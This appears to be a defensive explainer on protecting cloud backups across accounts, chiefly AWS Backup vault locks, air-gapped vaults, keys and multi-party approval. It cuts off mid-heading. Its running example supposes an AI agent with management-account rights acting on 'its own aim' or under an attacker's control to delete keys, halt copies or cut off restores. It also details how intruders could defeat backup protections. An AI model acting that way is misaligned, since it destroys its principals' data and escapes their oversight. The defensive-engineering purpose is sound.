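# Cross-account backup vaults and what cloud organization administrators can still do to them

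## Cloud accounts, organizations and the ways a backup can be lost

A cross-account backup is a copy of a company's data that the company keeps in a different cloud account from the one its systems run in. This limits damage because an intruder, a faulty script or a careless employee with full control of the first account has no rights in the second by default. Companies often add a time lock so that nobody can delete the copies before a set date. However, both accounts usually belong to one organization, whose administrators have rights across all its accounts. An administrator can be a person, a program or an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out tasks by issuing commands itself. How much protection a separate backup account gives depends a good deal on what these administrators can still do to it.

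### What an account separates

Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes an account as both a container for resources, such as storage buckets, databases and virtual machines, and the basic security boundary around them. Each user or role is an identity that belongs to one account, with credentials for signing in and policies that list what it may do. An identity from one account cannot access anything in another unless somebody explicitly allows it, even when the same company owns both. Full rights in the production account therefore don't allow an engineer, or a thief who has stolen the engineer's password, even to list the contents of the backup account.

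The isolation between cloud accounts has exceptions. Copying a backup from one account to another is itself cross-account access, so every cross-account backup requires a deliberate exception. Central management is a larger one. Companies with dozens or hundreds of accounts do not want to run each one separately, and all three major cloud providers let them manage all their accounts together.

### Who stands at the top

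The three providers use different words for much the same tree.

| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that holds resources | Account | Subscription | Project |
| Optional grouping | Organizational unit | Management group | Folder |
| Top of the tree | Organization root | Root management group, one per tenant | Organization |
| Who controls the top | Administrators in the management account | Global Administrators of the tenant | Super administrators and Organization Administrators |

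An AWS organization has one management account, and all its other accounts are member accounts. AWS calls the management account the "ultimate owner" of the organization. It pays the bills, creates and removes member accounts, and attaches policies to single accounts, groups of accounts or the root. A policy attached to the root applies to everything below it. The best-known type is the service control policy (SCP), which limits what users and roles in member accounts may do, even if their own account grants them more. SCPs do not restrict anyone in the management account. AWS gives this as a reason to keep resources out of that account and to leave routine work to delegated administrators, which are member accounts that can run one service, or manage policies, for the whole organization. A company that uses an organization only to combine its bills cannot attach these policies, but the full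 feature set is the default.

Azure stores identities separately from resources. A tenant is a directory in Microsoft Entra, the company's identity service. Each subscription uses exactly one tenant to authenticate users, though one tenant can serve many subscriptions. Management groups sit above the subscriptions, in up to six levels, under a single root. According to Microsoft's *What are Azure management groups?*, any role or policy assigned at the root applies to every resource in the directory, and nobody has access to the root by default.

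A Global Administrator, the top role in the tenant, can override that default. The role starts with no rights over Azure resources, because Entra roles and Azure roles are separate systems. But Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes a setting in the tenant's properties, available only to Global Administrators, that makes whoever turns it on a User Access Administrator at the top of the resource hierarchy. They can then assign roles in every subscription, including to their own account, and so give themselves access to the backups. Azure records the change in a directory-level log, separate from the standard activity logs.

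Google Cloud also ties its resource hierarchy to a user directory. Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* describes an organization at the top, optional folders below it, and projects that hold the resources. A role granted at one level applies to everything beneath it. The organization normally belongs to one Google Workspace or Cloud Identity account, which a company uses to manage its users. That account's super administrator appoints Organization Administrators, who can grant roles and define access policies. The Organization Administrator role is limited and does not even include permission to create a project, but its holders can assign themselves the roles they lack. *Manage multiple organization resources* describes super administrators' Organization Administrator privileges as "irrevocable", though their automatic control is limited to their own organization.

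Some newer Google Cloud customers have a standalone organization, which lacks the user directory. According to Google Cloud's *Set up standalone organizations*, the highest role in these is Organization Owner, and service accounts, the identities that programs use, cannot hold it. Providers rarely reserve the highest role for people in this way, though an owner can still let a program act under the owner's own login.

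### Recovery points, vaults and locks

AWS's *Backup creation, maintenance, and restore* (2025) defines a recovery point as the content of a resource, such as a disk volume or a database table, at a specified time, and uses the term interchangeably with "backup". AWS's *Backup vaults* defines a vault as a container that stores and organizes backups. Whoever creates a vault must specify an encryption key for it. The retention period is how long a recovery point stays in the vault before it expires and the provider deletes it.

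People use "immutable" for two different properties. Most backups on AWS are immutable in the narrow sense that nobody can edit them. AWS notes that a disk or database snapshot cannot change after its creation, but somebody with the right permission can still delete it. Google Cloud distinguishes the two properties by calling its vaults both "immutable" and "indelible". In backup products, "immutable" usually has the stronger meaning that the provider will block deletion and early expiry until a set date. This is the meaning that matters to a company afraid of its own administrators.

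One way to stop a deletion is a permission rule. For example, the company might attach an SCP to the backup account that forbids everyone in it to delete recovery points. This would stop a thief who had captured an administrator of that account, but an administrator in the management account could detach the SCP, and the deletion would then go through. A permission rule therefore protects recovery points only if every identity that can change the rule is reliable.

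The other way is a retention lock that the provider enforces. The backup service rejects any request to delete a recovery point before its retention period ends, no matter who sends it. No customer identity can grant an exception, so taking over a more privileged identity does not help an attacker.

Products often offer both permission rules and retention locks under similar names, and Azure's are easy to confuse. An Azure vault with immutability "enabled" blocks operations that could lose backups, but anyone with the Backup Contributor role can turn the setting off. Only "enabled and locked" is a retention lock, because that setting is irreversible. In Google Cloud, a vault's administrator sets a minimum retention of between 1 day and 99 years and may choose a date on which that minimum locks. The administrator can lower the minimum until that date, but afterwards even the project's owner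 can only raise it. AWS also has a removable mode and a permanent one, and in a locked vault it refuses early deletion even to the root user, the login with full access that comes with each account.

A retention lock guarantees only that a recovery point will stay in its vault until a set date. It does not protect the key that decrypts the recovery point, nor does it ensure that the owner can sign in and use it or that new recovery points will keep arriving.

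### One company, four losses

In this example, a company has three AWS accounts in one organization. The production account runs the customer database. The backup account, a member account where nobody does daily work, receives a copy of the database every day and keeps each copy for 35 days. The company has given an AI agent administrator rights in the management account for chores such as opening accounts and reducing the AWS bill.

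Apart from the agent, this layout is ordinary. AWS's reference design for ransomware recovery, updated in October 2026, puts the vault in a dedicated recovery account and uses SCPs to restrict that account to backup work. The design also has an account for testing restored data, which the example leaves out. AWS says that most customers isolate recovery by using separate accounts inside one organization. The stated aim is to stop a compromised production identity from modifying the controls around the backups. An identity in the management account is a different problem because it controls the SCPs.

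The company can lose its backups in four ways.

**Deletion** removes backup copies that already exist. If the vault has no lock, one identity with the right permission can do this very quickly. This is the loss people usually have in mind when they buy immutable storage, and the one a retention lock directly prevents.

**Key loss.** The copies survive, but nobody can decrypt them. According to AWS documentation, when AWS Backup, Amazon's backup service, copies a recovery point into another account, it encrypts the copy with the receiving vault's key for most types of resource. If the customer manages that key, an authorized user can schedule its deletion. AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which the key does not work but the customer can still cancel the deletion. After that, the data is unrecoverable. If someone schedules the deletion with the shortest wait, the key is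 gone a week later, while about 28 of the company's 35 copies are still in the vault. A vault lock would have protected those copies from deletion but would not have made them readable. Customers cannot delete keys that AWS manages or owns, so the company's exposure depends on which type of key it chooses when it sets up the vault.

In a **lockout**, the copies survive and the keys work, but the owner cannot reach them. Microsoft says that when an Azure subscription expires, the identities that used it lose access to its resources. On AWS, disabling a machine image blocks restores of the virtual machine backups that depend on it, even in a locked vault, until somebody re-enables the image. If the whole account is closed, AWS suspends it for 90 days with the backups intact. If nobody reopens the account in that time, AWS then deletes the vault's contents, even if the vault is locked. Even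 a temporary lockout may do most of the harm of a deletion if it happens while the production database is down.

**Expiry.** Backups can be lost without anyone touching the existing copies. If new copies stop arriving, the old ones still expire one by one as their retention periods end. AWS's *Backup deletion* states that recovery points are automatically deleted within 8 hours of expiry. If the last daily copy arrives on 1 March, the company's vault is empty by 6 April, even though the lock protected every copy for its full retention period. However, AWS Backup cannot delete an expired copy if somebody has removed the permissions it was using to do so, and the copy then stays in the vault with the status "expired". An attacker who disrupts backups by removing those permissions may therefore leave the company with more copies than one who only switches off the schedule.

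Clean backups can also expire while new copies are still being made. If the database has been silently corrupted, or an intruder has planted something in it, each day's copy includes the damage, and the last clean copy gets closer to its expiry date. For this reason, AWS advises companies to keep recovery points from before any realistic detection window. If copies are kept for 35 days and the damage goes unnoticed for six weeks, every clean copy will have expired.

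The four losses leave very different amounts of time to notice them. An unlocked vault can be emptied before anyone reads an alert, while deleting a key takes at least a week and expiry, in this company, takes five weeks. The extra time helps only if the person who notices still has the authority to reverse the change, which is less certain when the change came from the top of the organization.

The agent in the management account might do harm because it misreads an instruction, an attacker has taken control of it, or it is pursuing its own aim. In each case, it could use the same commands on the backups. If the company has put a permanent lock on the vault, which of the four losses can the agent still cause, and could an agent in the equivalent position in Azure or Google Cloud cause the same ones?

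## How AWS Backup copies data into another account

Suppose the example company's database runs on Amazon Aurora, a managed AWS database service. Every night, AWS Backup makes a recovery point in the production account and copies it to the backup account. The copy succeeds only if the production account is allowed to send it, the backup account is set to accept it, and the management account has turned on cross-account copying for the whole organization. Anyone who can change one of these settings can stop new copies from arriving.

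### One night's copy

A backup plan in the production account sets when AWS Backup runs, which vault holds the backup and for how long. The plan can also contain a copy rule, which gives the address of a second vault, including its account number and Region (the geographic area where AWS stores the data). The copy rule has its own retention period, so the company can keep the original for a week and the copy for 35 days.

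AWS Backup acts in the production account through a role, an identity that a service takes on to do a job. For a cross-account copy, this role must have `backup:CopyFromBackupVault` to copy the original and `backup:CopyIntoBackupVault` to write to another vault. AWS's standard policy for backup roles includes both permissions.

The permission to write is not enough, because the backup account must also allow the copy. Each vault can have an access policy, which lists who may do what to it, and AWS refuses the copy unless the destination vault's policy allows `backup:CopyIntoBackupVault`. The policy can grant this permission to a single role, an account, an organizational unit or the whole organization. AWS's setup wizard suggests granting it to the entire source account, which is broader than a nightly copy needs.

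Even a broad entry only lets production add backups, because AWS rejects every other cross-account action on the vault, including deletion. An intruder with full control of production could fill the vault with junk and run up the storage bill, but could not use this permission to delete any backups.

According to AWS re:Post, the company's support forum, the backup account pulls in the data using a role that AWS creates there automatically. The first copy of a resource is always full. Later copies usually contain only the changes, though Aurora snapshots are copied in full every time.

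Deleting the original does not affect a copy that has already arrived. However, a backup plan in production sets the copy's retention period, so somebody who can edit that plan could make future copies expire after one day, unless the destination vault enforces a minimum retention period.

The copy also offers fewer restore points than the original. Aurora's continuous backup lets a customer restore a database to a chosen moment, but AWS turns that backup into an ordinary snapshot when copying it to another account. If the company loses everything in production, it can go back only to the last nightly copy and may lose almost a day of transactions.

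AWS Backup cannot restore directly from one account into another. To get its data back, the company must either restore the recovery point inside the backup account or copy it into the account where it wants the database and restore it there. Copying it back requires the same kinds of permission in the opposite direction. AWS's *Backup and tag copy* rules out copying from cold or archive tiers, so a company that moves old disk backups to cold storage (a cheaper tier for rarely needed data) in the backup account must be ready to restore them there.

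### What AWS Backup cannot copy

AWS Backup can copy backups of most resource types to another account, with some easily missed exceptions. It can copy backups of tables in DynamoDB, an AWS database service, only if the customer has enabled AWS Backup's advanced features for them. It cannot copy backups of Redshift Serverless, a data warehouse service. If a resource type has no copy support, AWS Backup cannot copy its backups even to a second vault in the same account.

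Two database types in Amazon RDS, AWS's general database service, have names that are easy to confuse. AWS Backup can copy a "Multi-AZ instance", a database with a standby in another data center zone, to another account, but not a "Multi-AZ cluster". AWS's documentation is unclear about CloudFormation stacks, which are groups of resources that a customer creates from one template. The feature table shows no cross-account support for them, but a note about Regions implies that some Regions have it.

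Companies often want the copy in a different Region as well as a different account, so that a regional outage cannot affect both the original and the copy. For snapshots from RDS, Aurora, Neptune and DocumentDB, this used to take two copies, one to the new Region and one to the new account. On 30 October 2025, AWS combined them into a single action (AWS, 2025). On 27 August 2026, it added support for copying backups of FSx for NetApp ONTAP, a file storage service, to another account, another Region or both (AWS, 2026).

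Other limits depend on the Region. AWS Backup does not support cross-account copies of Neptune or Timestream databases in Regions that are off until a customer opts in to them. It cannot copy backups between AWS's Chinese Regions and Regions elsewhere. It can copy backups from the two US government Regions only within those two Regions.

### The switch in the management account

Cross-account copying is a setting for the whole organization. Only someone with the management account's credentials can turn it on or off, in the AWS Backup console or with a command. The administrators of the production and backup accounts cannot change it, even if they both agree. Turning it off stops new copies, although jobs may continue to run for up to 15 minutes.

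Once the setting is on, any account in the organization can share the contents of its vaults with any other, and any user of a member account can configure that account as a destination. An intruder in a production account might therefore copy the customer database to a neglected test account and read it there. AWS recommends using SCPs to limit the destinations by vault tag, account number, vault name or organizational unit. One of its examples allows copies into a particular account only if they go to a vault called "fort-knox".

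Both accounts must belong to the same organization. One customer tested this limit and described the result on re:Post, in *AWS Backup - Copying backups across accounts in separate AWS Organizations*. The customer shared a logically air-gapped vault from a recovery organization with an account in a production organization. The access policy allowed anybody to copy into the vault, and both organizations had cross-account backup turned on. The local backup succeeded, but the copy failed with an error stating that both accounts must be members of the same organization. Changing the encryption key made no difference.

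AWS's documentation gives the same rule, so the customer had not made a setup mistake. If the company uses AWS Backup's ordinary cross-account copying, the original and the copy will both be in accounts under the same management account when the copy is made. The company cannot avoid this by creating a second organization and pointing its backup plan there.

### Plans written from above

A company with hundreds of accounts will probably use backup policies instead of writing each backup plan by hand. These policies are text files that create backup plans across an organization. As with SCPs, an administrator can attach one at any level, from the root down to a single account. According to AWS's *Backup policies*, AWS combines all the policies that apply to an account into one "effective policy", and the resulting plan appears in that account's AWS Backup console.

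AWS calls this plan "immutable" only in the sense that users in the member account can view it but not change it. The management account can change it at any time. The restriction still prevents an intruder in production from shortening the copy's retention period by editing the plan.

The intruder may have other ways to interfere. A backup policy selects resources by type or by tag, a label that users attach to a resource. If the policy selects databases with the tag "backup: true", removing a database's tag takes it out of the plan. Selecting all Aurora databases by type prevents this. The plan also depends on a role and a vault that must already exist in the production account, and a production administrator may be able to delete the role.

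Policies merge when they contain plans with the same name. AWS gives the example of a policy for the whole organization that takes daily backups and keeps them for 7 days. The finance department needs 30 days, so an administrator attaches a second policy to its organizational unit that changes only the retention period. Finance accounts then keep their daily backups for 30 days, while all other accounts still keep theirs for 7. If the two plans had different names, finance accounts would get both plans.

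The person writing the lower policy controls the merge with operators. "Assign" replaces an inherited value, "append" adds to a list and "remove" takes items out of one. AWS's *Inheritance operators* notes that lower policies may use all of them by default. In an example from AWS's *Backup policy syntax and examples*, a lower policy moves the backups from a vault called "FortKnox" to the default vault and replaces the whole list of Regions. Whoever writes the higher policy can prevent this by blocking some or all of the operators in lower policies.

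Merging can also produce an invalid policy. A policy may be incomplete by design, with the schedule set at the root and the vault chosen further down, but the combined policy must contain every required element. If it does not, AWS Backup treats it as invalid and does not back up the affected resources. An administrator who removes an element from a policy at the root could therefore stop backups in accounts below it. As an alternative, AWS suggests making each policy complete by itself.

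For a cross-account copy, the policy must give the backup account's actual number. It must also name the Region, because copy rules have no placeholder for it. AWS re:Post's *Protect backups across your Organization with Logically Air-Gapped vaults* notes that each Region therefore needs its own copy rule, and that all the rules must fit within the policy's 10,000-character limit.

### The delegated administrator

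The management account can delegate some of this work to another account, which becomes a delegated administrator for AWS Backup. Because the delegated administrator is an account rather than a named person, it matters who can sign in to it and what roles they have there. The AWS Backup console allows up to five such accounts.

Registration only lets the account monitor backup, restore and copy jobs across the organization. The management account must complete a separate step in AWS Organizations to let it edit backup policies.

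| Power | Management account | Delegated administrator | Other member accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cross-account features on or off | Yes | No | No |
| Register or remove delegated administrators | Yes | No | No |
| Edit backup policies across the organization | Yes | Yes, after the separate step | No |
| Monitor jobs in all accounts | Yes | Yes | No |

The management account also decides which services an organization-wide plan covers. Each account has opt-in settings for the services that AWS Backup protects, but for plans that come from a backup policy, the management account's settings override the member account's. A delegated administrator cannot override them. Plans that users create locally in a member account still follow that account's settings.

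Delegation keeps routine work out of the management account, but a delegated administrator with policy rights can still edit the backup plans so that they stop sending copies, leaving the vault to empty gradually as existing copies expire. The role doesn't allow the administrator to delete copies already in the vault. However, if the company registers the backup account itself as the delegated administrator, the same people have access to both the schedule and the stored copies, so a separate account for the delegated role seems better.

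### Two keys for one database

The production key encrypts the database and its original recovery point. AWS Backup encrypts the nightly copy with the destination vault's key, so once the copy exists, it no longer depends on the production key.

To read the original, the backup account needs permission to use the production key. The customer can grant this permission for a customer managed key because the customer writes its access rules. AWS managed keys, which AWS creates for a customer's use with a particular service, have fixed access rules, so the customer cannot share them with another account.

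The encryption keys a company can use for the copy depend on whether the resource is "fully managed" by AWS Backup. This means, among other things, that the resource's backups can be encrypted with a different key from the resource itself.

| Resource types | Key for the source | Key for the destination vault |
|---|---|---|
| Fully managed, including S3 storage buckets, EFS file systems, DynamoDB with advanced features, Timestream and VMware virtual machines | Customer managed or AWS managed; the company must share a customer managed key | Customer managed, or the AWS managed key for AWS Backup |
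| Not fully managed, including Aurora, RDS, DocumentDB, Neptune, EC2 virtual machines and their EBS disks | If encrypted, a customer managed key that the company shares | Customer managed |

AWS warns that customers cannot copy backups of an RDS database to another account if the database is encrypted with the default key, and the same restriction applies to Aurora. A company that accepted the default key when it created its database may discover this late, and then has to change to a customer managed key or use a more complicated workaround.

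AWS Backup encrypts most cross-account copies even if the original was unencrypted, but copies of unencrypted Aurora, DocumentDB and Neptune clusters stay unencrypted. Deleting a key can't make those copies unreadable, but anyone who gains access to them can read the data.

Under these rules, the company can use the AWS managed key, which no customer can delete, for backups of S3 buckets and file systems. An encrypted Aurora database in an ordinary vault requires a customer managed key, which some identity in the company will probably be able to delete. Each vault has one key, so storing the bucket backups in the same vault as the database exposes them to the same risk. Putting them in a separate vault would avoid that. Logically air-gapped vaults can use keys that AWS owns or, since November 2025, customer managed keys (AWS, 2025).

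An administrator can disable a key without deleting it, which blocks its use until someone enables it again. Changing the key's access rules can have much the same effect. AWS lists revoked permissions and explicit denials among the causes of failed backup jobs. It also describes a worse case, in which the backup role has no access to the key and the job is marked as successful even though it has not backed up the objects. A company that only checks for failed jobs would miss this, but a test restore would reveal it.

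Deleting the vault key is permanent. Suppose an engineer in the backup account is clearing out old keys on 1 March, mistakes the vault key for an unused one and schedules its deletion with the shortest wait, 7 days. That night's copy fails, and so does the next. Nobody looks into the errors in time to cancel the deletion, and AWS destroys the key on 8 March.

On 10 March the company loses its production account. The vault still lists 25 recovery points, made between 4 and 28 February. Every attempt to restore one fails, although the newest does not expire until 4 April and the company still pays for them.

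If the engineer had deleted the production key instead, the original recovery points in production would have become unreadable and new copies would have stopped, but the 25 copies in the backup account would still have worked.

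## Vault Lock and logically air-gapped vaults in AWS

Once the nightly copy is in the backup account, the company can use a time lock to prevent its early deletion. It can turn on AWS Backup Vault Lock for an ordinary vault, or it can create a logically air-gapped vault, which is permanently locked from the start and keeps its contents in an account that AWS owns. An air-gapped vault can also let the company reach its data when nobody can sign in to the backup account, and by default it removes the risk of losing the encryption key.

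### Governance mode and compliance mode

AWS introduced Vault Lock in October 2021 and does not charge extra for it. While a lock is on, AWS Backup rejects every request to delete a recovery point early or change its retention period. The lock has two modes, which differ in whether anyone can remove it.

In governance mode, any user with the right permission can remove the lock and then delete the backups. An administrator of the backup account will probably have that permission, so governance mode is mainly useful against mistakes and staff with limited rights.

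In compliance mode, the lock becomes permanent after a cooling-off period that AWS calls "grace time". AWS's *PutBackupVaultLockConfiguration* gives a minimum of 72 hours and a maximum of 36,500 days (about 100 years) for this period. Until it ends, a user with permission can change or remove the lock. Later attempts fail with an error, and AWS says its own support staff cannot remove the lock either.

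The grace time lets a company correct a bad setting, but it also lets an intruder with enough rights remove the lock and then delete the backups. While the lock is in place during this period, AWS Backup already blocks deletions and reports the vault as "Locked: true". If an engineer types 300 days instead of 3, the vault will therefore look locked for most of a year while the lock can still be removed.

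On the command line, the lock's mode depends on the `ChangeableForDays` parameter. If the engineer leaves it out, AWS Backup creates a governance lock. The company can confirm that a lock is permanent by checking that the vault has a lock date and that the date has passed.

### Retention limits

A lock can also set minimum and maximum retention periods, both of which are optional on an ordinary vault. If a backup or copy job specifies a retention period outside these limits, the job fails.

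If an intruder in production edits the backup plan so that copies expire after one day, a 35-day minimum retention period on the vault makes the next copy job fail. The company loses its new copies with or without the minimum, but a failed job is easier to notice than a successful one whose copy expires after a day.

The maximum retention period limits the company's storage costs. Without one, an intruder who can copy backups into the vault could set them to be kept for decades, and once the lock is permanent, nobody could delete them early. With a maximum of 35 days, those backups expire within five weeks.

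Locking a vault also prevents early deletion of the recovery points already in it. However, the lock's retention limits do not apply to them, so a copy with two days left still expires in two days. AWS warns customers to look for old recovery points with retention set to "Always" before the grace period ends, because afterwards the company will have to keep and pay for them indefinitely.

### What people can still change in a locked vault

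A permanent lock prevents changes to the vault's retention limits and to the lock itself. The vault's access policy is a separate setting, so the lock should not stop an administrator of the backup account from withdrawing the production account's permission to copy backups into the vault. Existing copies would stay, but no new ones would arrive. Tags are also separate, and AWS lets users add, change and remove them on existing recovery points.

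Vault Lock also covers only actions taken through AWS Backup. Some backups are visible in other services, where people can act on them. A user can share a disk snapshot in a locked vault with another account, or move it to a different storage tier, using commands from EC2, the virtual machine service. EC2 will not delete the snapshot, but sharing it with an outsider exposes the data.

AWS suggests blocking these EC2 commands with permission rules or SCPs. The rules must exempt the roles that the backup plans use, because AWS Backup needs the same commands to copy backups across accounts and move them to cold storage.

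A legal hold keeps selected recovery points, for example during a lawsuit, until an authorized user releases it, even if their retention periods end first. Because somebody can release it, a hold does not replace a compliance lock, but it could keep the last clean copies from expiring while the company investigates an intrusion.

### Creating an air-gapped vault

According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, the administrator names the vault, must set minimum and maximum retention periods, with a minimum of at least 7 days, and can choose an encryption key. The vault is ready within a few minutes.

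A logically air-gapped vault's compliance lock appears to have no grace time. In AWS's sample output, the vault's lock date matches its creation date to the millisecond. If the administrator chooses the wrong retention limits, the remedy is to delete the vault while it is still empty and create another.

The production account can then send its nightly copy to this vault as it would to an ordinary one. However, AWS Backup stores the data in an account that belongs to the AWS Backup service, and the vault in the company's backup account only provides access to it. The backups therefore appear in the company's activity logs as shared outside the organization.

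This arrangement can conflict with a company's security tools. To copy a virtual machine backup, AWS Backup briefly gives the AWS-owned account access to the machine image and its disk snapshots. Some companies run software that automatically revokes any sharing with outside accounts, which makes the copy fail unless they exempt AWS Backup.

Customers cannot sign in to the AWS-owned account, so their EC2 commands probably cannot reach the snapshots stored there. However, AWS warns that no EC2 recovery point can be restored if its machine image is disabled, even under a legal hold, and it lists no exception for air-gapped vaults.

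By default, AWS encrypts each air-gapped vault with a key that it owns and uses for no other vault. AWS deletes the key only after someone deletes the empty vault. This helps the example company a lot, because an ordinary vault requires a customer managed key for encrypted Aurora copies. The source database must still use a customer managed key, as it must for an ordinary cross-account copy. Air-gapped vaults do not accept backups of unencrypted Aurora databases.

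A company can choose a customer managed key for the vault instead of the default AWS-owned key, usually because its own rules or a regulator require one. AWS recommends the AWS-owned key, but advises companies that cannot use it to keep the customer managed key in another account, in a second organization used only for recovery. If the key is in the backup account, an administrator there can delete it, a risk that the AWS-owned key removes. AWS Backup cannot change a vault's key after creating the vault.

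### Additions and current limits

AWS previewed air-gapped vaults in one Region in August 2023, and AWS released them generally a year later. It has since added several features.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2024 | General release |
| 12 March 2025 | Support for three FSx file systems: Lustre, Windows File Server and OpenZFS |
| 17 June 2025 | Multi-party approval for recovery |
| 6 November 2025 | Customer managed keys |
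| 17 November 2025 | Direct backup into an air-gapped vault |
| 12 February 2026 | Single-step copies from other Regions for Aurora, Neptune and DocumentDB |
| 12 March 2026 | Support for EKS, AWS's service for running containerized applications |

On 26 August 2026, AWS extended support for DocumentDB backups to nine more Regions.

Backing up directly to an air-gapped vault saves money because the company no longer has to keep a second copy in an ordinary vault. For resource types that AWS Backup does not fully manage, such as Aurora, AWS still makes a temporary snapshot in an ordinary vault, copies it to the air-gapped vault and then deletes the snapshot. If the copy fails, AWS keeps the snapshot so that the company has at least one usable backup.

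However, direct backup works only within one account. If the company used it for the production database, the air-gapped vault would belong to the production account. Someone could manually copy a backup from there to an air-gapped vault in the backup account, but a backup plan cannot schedule copies between two air-gapped vaults. A company that wants an air-gapped copy in a separate account every night should therefore keep making an ordinary backup first.

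Air-gapped vaults also accept fewer types of backup than ordinary ones. In late August 2026, AWS's feature table showed no support for ordinary RDS databases, although the 2023 preview had included RDS. It also showed no support for FSx for NetApp ONTAP, SAP HANA databases, Redshift Serverless, CloudFormation stacks or DynamoDB tables without the advanced features. The table listed FSx for OpenZFS as unsupported too, but AWS announced support for it in March 2025, so that row is probably a mistake.

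The Chinese and US government Regions have no air-gapped vaults. Six newer Regions, including Calgary and Mexico, have them, but AWS does not support copying backups into them from another account or Region. The example company could not use its design there.

### Sharing a vault with another account

An administrator of the backup account can use AWS Resource Access Manager (RAM) to share an air-gapped vault with other accounts, in the same organization or a different one. The administrator must name each account, because AWS does not allow sharing a vault with a whole organization or organizational unit. Someone in each receiving account then has 12 hours to accept.

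After that, the receiving account can see the recovery points and restore them without copying them first. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether that account can also copy them. Ordinary vaults do not work with RAM.

Sharing also gets around part of the rule that backups can be copied only within one organization, because the company can restore them in an account that its usual management account does not control.

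Restores of virtual machines can fail because of a setting called Allowed AMIs, which limits the machine images that an account can use. If the setting is on, its list must include the name `aws-backup-vault`, or the restore stops with an error that the source image was not found. A monthly test restore would reveal this before an emergency.

Whoever controls the backup account controls RAM sharing. An intruder in that account could end the share just before the company needs it. The intruder could also share the vault with an outside account and restore the customer database there, since a time lock doesn't prevent theft.

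### Multi-party approval

With multi-party approval, a group of people can vote to open the vault to another account, even if the company has lost control of the backup account. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends the following setup:

1. The company creates a second organization for recovery, with at least one recovery account in it.
2. In that organization's management account, an administrator sets up IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for staff, and invites people to join an approval team.
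3. The administrator uses RAM to share the team with the backup account and the recovery account.
4. An administrator of the backup account assigns the team to the vault.

The management account of the original organization must also opt in to the feature. AWS's *Multi-party approval* (2025) requires a team of 3 to 20 approvers, all of whom must accept their invitations within 24 hours for the team to become active. At least two people must approve each request, and AWS advises setting the required number of approvals below the team's size so that one absence does not block a recovery.

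If an intruder takes over the backup account, someone in the recovery account can request access to the vault. The request must include the vault's full address, so the company should keep a copy of it outside the backup account. AWS then emails the approvers, who have 24 hours to vote. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* states that not voting counts as a rejection. To vote, each approver must enter a six-digit code from a second email.

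When enough people have approved, AWS Backup creates a "restore access backup vault" in the recovery account. This vault contains no data of its own, but it lets the recovery account restore the database from the original vault. The method still works for 90 days after somebody closes the backup account.

According to AWS's *Requester tasks*, the intruder would need the current team's approval to replace the team, detach it from the vault or revoke access that it has granted. Assigning a vault's first team does not require a team's approval. If the company has left the vault without a team, the intruder could assign one made up of accomplices, and the company would then need their votes to replace it. It is therefore worth assigning a team as soon as the vault exists.

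The approval team votes only on these operations, not on closing the backup account, deleting a customer managed key or sharing the vault through RAM.

An approval team can also stop working because people change jobs or ignore their email. If too few active approvers remain, they cannot approve even the changes needed to repair the team, and the company has to ask AWS Support for help. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test votes that let an administrator check whether approvers still respond.

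### If an attacker controls the organization that hosts the team

An administrator of the recovery organization cannot add people to an active team without the team's approval. But an administrator who also controls Identity Center could try to reset the approvers' passwords and vote in their names. AWS added the emailed codes in February 2026 to prevent this, and in May it announced them for votes on air-gapped vaults. The codes do not help much if the attacker can also read the approvers' email. AWS also recommends managing the approvers' identities in an outside system, so that Identity Center administrators cannot change their passwords.

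Disabling the team is easier than impersonating it. If somebody deletes the Identity Center instance, the team stops working because its approvers can no longer open the voting page. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting*, the company then creates a new instance, names new approvers and opens a support ticket, and AWS reviews the case before helping to recover the team. An attacker in control of the organization could make the same request, so security depends heavily on that review.

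An attacker who controls only the recovery organization can block emergency access or, if they control enough approval votes, read the backups. The attacker cannot delete the backups through the restore access vault, and the company can still restore from the backup account. The company is locked out only if it also loses access to the backup account.

AWS also describes a version of multi-party approval in which the production and recovery accounts belong to the same organization. This helps if the company loses one account. But in the example company, the AI agent in the management account would then have authority over the organization containing the vault, the recovery account and the approval team.

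AWS stores approval teams only in US East (N. Virginia), so problems in that Region can delay a vote about a vault in Europe or Asia.

### How far the air gap goes

An air-gapped system traditionally has no network connection to other systems, as with a backup tape in a safe. A logically air-gapped vault is always online, and the company manages it with the same console and commands as an ordinary vault. It also belongs to a normal AWS account, and if that account closes permanently, the backups are lost despite the lock.

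A logically air-gapped vault does separate backups from the customer's accounts, but less completely than its name suggests. AWS keeps the stored data, and by default the encryption key, where no customer login can reach them directly. The customer's accounts still hold the settings that control who can access the vault and whether new copies arrive.

The table compares an air-gapped vault that uses the default key with an ordinary vault in compliance mode. Both are in the backup account.

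| Loss | Ordinary vault in compliance mode | Logically air-gapped vault |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | AWS Backup refuses early deletion, but users can remove the lock during the grace time | AWS Backup refuses early deletion from the start |
| Key loss | Possible for encrypted Aurora copies, which need a customer managed key | No customer can delete the key while the vault holds backups |
| Lockout | The company needs the backup account to restore or copy the data | Another account can restore the data through RAM or multi-party approval |
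| Expiry | Copies expire on schedule if new ones stop arriving | The same |

The air-gapped vault is clearly better for the example company's Aurora database, provided the company assigns an approval team and tests it. If the company also has an ordinary RDS database, it will need a second vault in compliance mode and will need to protect that vault's key separately.

Neither vault helps if the nightly copies stop. A longer retention period would give the company more time to notice, but the company would also pay for more storage and, once the lock is permanent, could not shorten the period for copies already in the vault.

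## What the AWS management account can change in a backup account

The example company now sends its nightly copies to a locked vault, and its AI agent still has administrator rights in the management account. To read or delete anything in the backup account, the agent also needs an identity inside that account. AWS lists three ways into a member account: its root user, an administrator role that AWS creates in new accounts, and IAM Identity Center. CloudFormation StackSets, a deployment tool, can provide a fourth. The agent can also change the policies and settings that apply to the backup account from the management account, without entering the backup account.

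### What the agent could do once inside

If the agent has entered the backup account as an administrator, it can cause all four losses in an ordinary vault without a lock, and it can delete all 35 copies at once.

A compliance lock that has taken effect prevents the deletion. The agent could still destroy the vault's customer managed key, withdraw production's permission to send copies, or delete the roles that staff use for restores.

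If an air-gapped vault uses an AWS-owned key, the agent cannot destroy the key, but it could still end a RAM share and block new copies.

### The role that comes with a new account

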